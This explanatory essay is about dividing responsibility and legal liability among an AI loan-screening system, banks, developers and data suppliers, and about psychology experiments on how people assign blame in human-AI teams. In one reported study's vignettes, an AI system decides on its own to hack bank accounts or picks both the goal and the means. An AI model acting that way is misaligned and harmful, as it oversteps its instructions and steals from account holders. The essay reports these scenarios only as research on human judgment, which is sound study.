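Qi, Schölkopf and Jin list the AI system as a responsible party alongside the designer of its flagging mechanism. One defense of this view is that the formal definitions need only a set of available actions, probabilities for their results, and costs. M has several possible outputs, and the bank can specify what probabilities M should have assigned to their results, given the data it had. If M failed to use evidence that a well-built system would have used, its blameworthiness is as easy to calculate as A's.

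A formula that accepts the AI system M as an input doesn't show that M can properly be blamed. M can't regret a refusal or compensate the applicant, and people chose its data, its objective and the threshold at which it flags a file. Those who oppose blaming M argue that it only transmits the responsibility of those people, and that a high contribution score for M is a reason to examine what they did.

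This second view has a difficulty, because M's contribution may be large even when nobody is much at fault. Suppose a careful developer builds a system that wrongly refuses one good applicant in a hundred, and no available method would have done better. M's vote can be decisive for a particular wrongful refusal, but the developer did nothing wrong that M could pass on. This is one way a responsibility gap arises. The developer and the bank can still be answerable for accepting that error rate, and for whether anyone looks for the mistakes and corrects them. That seems to describe their responsibility better than saying they inherited M's vote.

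The law must still determine who bears the applicant's loss. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that under current American law on compensation for harm, an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault. In their experiment, 36 percent of mock jurors nevertheless assigned some of the fault to an AI system.

Suppose a jury would like to assign 40 percent of the fault for a wrongful refusal to M, 30 percent to the bank, 20 percent to the developer and 10 percent to the supplier of the applicant's data. M's share could then go to several places:

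| Treatment of M's 40 percent | Bank | Developer | Data supplier | Applicant's uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank answers for M as it would for an employee | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| The developer answers for M as it would for a product | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| The others absorb it in proportion to their own fault | 50% | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| Nobody takes it | 30% | 20% | 10% | 40% |

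The argument for the first row is that an employer is normally liable for an employee's entire share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues point out that applying the same rule to AI systems would stop a company from reducing its liability by replacing staff with software. In a Pennsylvania case, the rule also made an employer liable for the full damages. The jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer, and the court added the two, which put the employer over the state's 60 percent threshold.

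The second row corresponds to strict product liability, under which the victim needn't prove negligence. The traditional rationale is that a manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost among its customers. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the European Union applies strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, while no American state has adopted such a rule for AI. Strict liability suits the careful developer's case because it compensates the victim without assigning fault to anyone.

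When one party can't pay its share, American law sometimes divides that share among the others, usually in proportion to their fault, as in the third row. But under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so the victim loses the unpaid one, as in the fourth row. In 2026, Colorado passed a law covering discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced. It bases each developer's or deployer's share on its relative fault, and doesn't automatically assign the system's part to either.

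Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover everything she is owed from any one liable party, so percentages of fault matter less to her. The party that pays must then try to recover the others' shares from them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this rule for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. A bank with 30 percent of the fault might then have to pay all of the applicant's compensation. Friedenberg and Halpern don't think such a rule implies that every liable party is fully to blame. They conclude that legal liability depends on more than blameworthiness.

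## Do people judge contribution as the measures do?

Jurors who divide fault among a bank, a developer and an AI system rely on their own sense of who caused the outcome rather than calculating Shapley values. Psychologists have compared that sense with some of the formal measures by asking people to rate the members of small groups and, more recently, of teams that include an AI system.

### Counting triangles

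In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) had 69 people each play a game with three computer teammates. Every player had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. Participants then saw everyone's answers and the team's result, and rated each player's responsibility for that result from 0 to 10.

Each participant played under one of three rules. Under the "sum" rule, the team lost if its members' errors added up to more than 6. Under the "least" rule, it lost if any member was off by more than 2. Under the "most" rule, it won if at least one member was exactly right.

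Suppose a team loses under the "least" rule because John is off by 4 and Toby by 3. If only one of them had done better, the team would still have lost. Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared three predictions for such cases, with the degree of responsibility multiplied by 10 to fit the scale:

| Player | Error | Responsibility matches the error | But-for test | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
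| John | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Toby | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Mark | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kathy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The but-for test gives John, whose answer was bad enough to lose the round, the same score as Kathy, whose answer was good enough to win it. The degree of responsibility gives them different scores, because John would have been pivotal had Toby done better. The degree of responsibility also predicted participants' ratings best, with a median correlation of 0.61 across participants, compared with 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for matching the error. It was the best predictor for 52 participants, and matching the error was best for the other 17.

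However, participants blamed a player who was off by 4 more than one who was off by 3, even when either error was enough to lose. The degree of responsibility doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on how many players would have to change, not on how much.

Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, tested whether people were simply dividing a fixed amount of blame among the players who failed. They used teams whose members had different roles. A similar rule in the loan example would require M and at least one officer to pass the application. Suppose A wrongly rejects a good application. If B also rejects it and M passes it, A's rejection is pivotal. If M rejects it and B passes it, both of their choices would have to change before A's mattered. Two agents rejected the application in each case, so dividing a fixed amount would give A the same blame. But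 participants blamed a player more when a teammate in M's position had succeeded than when a teammate in B's position had. They were evidently considering how the team's rule combined individual results.

### Indispensable and surprising members

The degree of responsibility can also rank cases in the opposite order from people's judgments. Suppose M and A both wrongly reject a loan application. If the loan needed only one pass, each rejection is pivotal and has a degree of 1. If it needed both passes, each rejection has a degree of only 1/2. In team games with these two structures, *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) found that people gave a failing player more responsibility when everyone had to succeed than when one success was enough.

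They explain this by criticality, meaning how important a member seems before anyone has acted. One definition is the proportion by which a member's failure lowers the team's chance of success. If a loan needs a pass from both M and A, each has a criticality of 1, because the bank can't lend if either one withholds a pass. If one pass is enough and each agent passes half of all files, each has a criticality of 1/2.

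The Penrose measure is the same in both arrangements, so it doesn't capture the difference. Coleman's power to prevent action at least ranks them in the same order as people do. Lagnado and colleagues tested a measure equivalent to Penrose's for team games, and its correlation with people's ratings of criticality was 0.62. A simple rule had a correlation of 0.97. It gives full criticality to any member the team can't do without and divides criticality equally among members who can replace each other.

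Players still received higher ratings when they were closer to being pivotal. When the team's task stayed the same, a player's average rating was 48 out of 100 if two other results would have had to change to make the player pivotal, 58 if one would have, and 82 if the player was already pivotal. But when the degree of responsibility stayed at 1/2, the average rose from 25 to 66 as criticality increased. Across all the cases, the correlation with the ratings was 0.77 for the degree alone and 0.90 for the degree combined with criticality.

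The but-for test did almost as well as the degree of responsibility in this experiment, at 0.74 alone and 0.89 with criticality. This is weak evidence for the but-for test, because the two measures made nearly the same predictions for the chosen cases. The but-for test can't explain why a player who was two changes away from mattering got 48 instead of 0.

People's judgments of responsibility also depend on who cast the vote. Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum, in *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, asked 208 people to judge the responsibility of members of three- or five-person committees. They rated members as more responsible the closer they were to being pivotal, and also when they voted against their own party or against most of the committee. If officer B approves nearly everyone and A rejects nearly everyone, people would probably hold B more responsible than A for a refusal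 they both voted for. Any measure based only on the voting rule and the votes must give A and B the same score.

Some of this extra responsibility may reflect a judgement of character. In *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) asked participants how important a committee member's vote was and how surprising it was. The answers predicted responsibility ratings in a second experiment. In later experiments, importance mattered more for responsibility, while surprise mattered more for judgements of how wrong the vote was. People may therefore infer more about B's character from a surprising vote than about the vote's effect on the outcome.

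### A late arrival at work

People may apply different standards to the human and the machine in the same team. In 2024, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg showed 50 participants 16 simulated car journeys in which a human and an AI system shared the driving and always arrived late (*Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*). The human knew which roads were closed, the AI system knew which had traffic jams, and neither knew about accidents. At some point the AI system asked whether to switch drivers, and the human decided.

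Their model of the human's responsibility combines two quantities. E is how likely the human was to make the opposite decision, given what they knew at the time. S is the chance that the car would have arrived on time if they had. The predicted rating is

α₁ + α₂E + α₃S + α₄(E × S),

where the α terms are weights fitted to participants' ratings. For the AI system, the model uses the chance that the car would have arrived on time had the AI system not helped at all, and adds some responsibility when the human gets less.

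Tsirtsis and colleagues compared this model with a simple count of how long each party drove. The table gives each method's correlation with the average ratings:

| Prediction based on | Human's responsibility | AI system's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent driving | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| The counterfactual model | 0.83 | 0.64 |

The AI system's ratings were better predicted by time spent driving than by what would have happened without it. This is like rating M by how much work it does on a file. But the AI system's ratings varied little between journeys. Also, only the human could decide who drove, so the experiment can't show whether people judged the AI system differently because it was a machine or because it was an assistant.

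People held the human more responsible than the AI system overall. They held the human even more responsible when the human's decision about who should drive was wrong given what the human knew, but their average rating of the AI system was the same whether the human decided well or badly.

The experiment also included pairs of journeys that were identical except for whether a street on the untaken route had a traffic jam. The opposite decision would have got the car to work on time in only one journey of each pair. This difference, which is what a but-for test detects, raised the human's rating by only about 6.5 points out of 100 (95 percent interval −0.8 to 13.8).

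Participants also differed widely. The full counterfactual model was the best predictor overall, but it was best for only 3 of the 50 participants, while time spent driving was best for 21.

### Who hacked the bank?

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, reversed the roles of the human and the AI system. They told participants in Britain and the United States about a user, an AI system and a theft from hacked bank accounts. In the low-agency condition, the user told the AI system to get money by hacking the accounts. In the medium-agency condition, the user only asked it to make money quickly, and it chose to hack the accounts. In the high-agency condition, it chose both the goal and the means after the user mentioned his political ambitions.

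A further experiment swapped the roles, so that the AI system gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. Participants rated each party's causality, blame and ability to foresee the outcome on separate scales from 0 to 100. In each cell below, the human's average comes first and the AI system's second.

| What happened | Causality | Blame | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human told AI to hack the bank | 82, 62 | 87, 47 | 81, 52 |
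| AI told human to hack the bank | 84, 56 | 87, 57 | 76, 65 |
| Human asked for money, AI chose to hack | 51, 80 | 50, 74 | 42, 69 |
| AI asked for money, human chose to hack | 93, 27 | 94, 26 | 81, 32 |
| AI chose both the goal and the means | 48, 78 | 49, 73 | 41, 69 |

When the instruction specified the crime, participants rated the human higher, whichever role the human had. When it left the means open, they gave higher ratings to whoever chose to hack the bank. Being human still seems to have mattered in that case, because participants rated humans who made that choice 93 for causality and AI systems 80.

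Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI system that follows a detailed order as having little freedom to refuse, but see a human as always able to say no. Giving the system its own goal, in addition to its own choice of means, made no significant difference.

In the hacking cases, participants gave the human more of the blame, whether the human ordered the hack or obeyed an AI system that ordered it. The second result differs from what earlier research on humans and companies might suggest, which is that people hold the decision-maker more responsible. In *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), for example, participants held a company that made decisions about a faulty oil rig more responsible than the company that installed it.

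The ratings also differ from the but-for test's results. When the user ordered the hack, participants thought the theft would have been about equally unlikely without the user (24 out of 100) and without the AI system (22). Yet they rated the user 20 points higher for causality. Under both the but-for test and the degree of responsibility, the user and the AI system would count equally, since the theft needed both.

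Adding a developer who had skipped security tests or ignored their results lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI system. The drop was larger when the user had only asked for money. The user's request was as necessary as before, so none of this should affect a but-for test.

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, his causality rating fell from 51 to 25, while the language model got 69 and the tool 78.

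If every agent in such a chain is necessary, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, however many agents the analyst counts. The Shapley value would fall from 1/2 each for two agents to 1/3 each for three. The user's rating did fall, but the ratings added up to about 130 with one AI system and 172 with two components, so participants weren't dividing a fixed total.

Whether people blame a machine more or less than a human varies across the earlier studies that Carro and Lagnado review. In some studies of autonomous vehicles, people blamed the system more than the human, but in a study set in agriculture, they blamed a robot less than a human who made the same decision.

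### Advisers and the people they advise

An AI adviser can have a large total effect on a decision even when its own vote has no direct effect. Experiments at Stanford suggest that people assign extra responsibility to someone who influences others, but less than the total effect would imply.

In one experiment from *Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026), five club members voted on a proposal. Before everyone voted in private, some members acted as mentors and advised one or two others, much as M advises the officers. Participants used a 0-to-10 scale to rate the responsibility of each member who voted with the majority. Mentors averaged 8.3, members who voted independently 7.3, and members who had received advice 7.1.

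People held mentors more responsible when more of the people they advised voted with them. The average was 8.5 when all did and 7.9 when none did. Even a mentor whose advice nobody followed was held slightly more responsible than an independent voter, though the 7.9 average is imprecise. As with criticality, people seem to respond to the influence a role could have as well as the influence it had.

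Mentors were rated only slightly higher than independent voters, at 8.3 compared with 7.3. Suppose a mentor advises two members, who each vote the mentor's way 70 percent of the time, as they did on average in the experiment, and the other two members vote by coin toss. Changing the mentor's position, and letting the advised members react, changes the proposal's chance of passing by 65.5 percentage points. Changing an independent member's vote changes it by 25.5 points. The ratings are much closer together than these effects, although ratings need not increase in proportion to probabilities.

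In another experiment, some members could see a colleague's vote before casting their own. Participants gave a rating of 8.3 to a voter who knew that others could see the vote, 7.9 to one who didn't know, and 7.6 to independent voters. Knowing about their influence raised voters' ratings even though it didn't change that influence, so the ratings are closer to blame than to causal contribution.

But influence also mattered when participants judged things without minds. In a third experiment, they rated gears in a toy that worked if at least three of its five gears turned. Gears that could turn others got 8.4, the gears they could turn got 7.2, and independent gears got 6.7. Hu and colleagues reanalysed their data, allowing the effects to differ between participants, and still found higher ratings for influential gears and mentors. The ranking of the less influential roles was less reliable.

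None of these experiments included an AI system. The results with gears suggest that people would give M some extra responsibility for its influence whether or not they think it has a mind. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest otherwise, because participants gave an AI system low ratings when it proposed a goal and a human chose the means. Advice to refuse a loan falls between an order and a vague request, so it is hard to predict how people would divide responsibility between M and an officer who followed it.

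### Do intuitions count against a measure?

Some formal measures aren't meant to match what people think. If the bank wants to know how many refusals would have been loans without M, the total effect is the right answer even if most people underestimate it. The Penrose measure doesn't depend on people's judgments either. Agreement with those judgments also doesn't prove that a measure is right. Students in Douer and Meyer's inspection experiments put their own contributions in roughly the right order, but this doesn't show that entropy is the correct way to measure them.

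Evidence of this kind challenges Chockler and Halpern more directly, because they defend their definitions with examples. If people reliably give more responsibility to an agent with a degree of 1/2 than to one with a degree of 1, that is a counterexample of the kind Halpern takes seriously. He could still reply that participants were rating something other than causation. Most of the experiments asked how "responsible" someone was, and people may answer partly by thinking about duties or character.

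Asking separately about causality doesn't fully solve this. When Carro and Lagnado did so, the answers were close to those for blame in most conditions. Either the more blameworthy agent usually contributed more, or participants' views of who was at fault influenced their views of who caused the theft. The second explanation seems more likely for the low-agency condition, where participants saw almost no difference in what would have happened without each party.

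Intuitions may also be least reliable in the cases where people most need a measure. Glymour and colleagues object that philosophers base their definitions of causation on intuitions about a small subset of possible causal structures. In response, Lagnado and colleagues accept that generalising from such cases is dangerous and that intuitions may be unstable in complex cases. They also suspect that people are good at imagining alternatives that favour their own side of a dispute.

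Courts can't easily set intuition aside. Carro and Lagnado describe their research as descriptive rather than normative, but they point out that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. A company that tells a jury its system had a degree of responsibility of 1/6 may be using the formula correctly and still not persuade them.

Lagnado and colleagues describe an inquest that illustrates how common sense identifies causes. Three police marksmen shot a barrister during a siege at his London home, and the post-mortem found that each of three wounds could have killed him by itself. No single shot passes the but-for test, but each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. The post-mortem treated all three wounds as causes of death.

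The harder question was whether the police had contributed to the death by mishandling the siege, for instance by not considering whether to let the barrister's wife speak to him. The jury criticised the police but decided that these failings had not contributed to his death. His family and friends disagreed. A better measure could not have settled the dispute, which was about what would have happened if she had spoken to him.

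Deferring to common sense is a problem, though, when the judgement depends on something that shouldn't matter. The user who asked for money did the same thing in both versions of Carro and Lagnado's scenario, yet his causality rating halved when they described the AI as two components instead of one system. A lawyer for such a user would have good reason to describe the system in parts, and a lawyer for the developer would have good reason to describe it as a whole. A court could reduce the problem by settling how many agents to count before asking a jury what each one caused.
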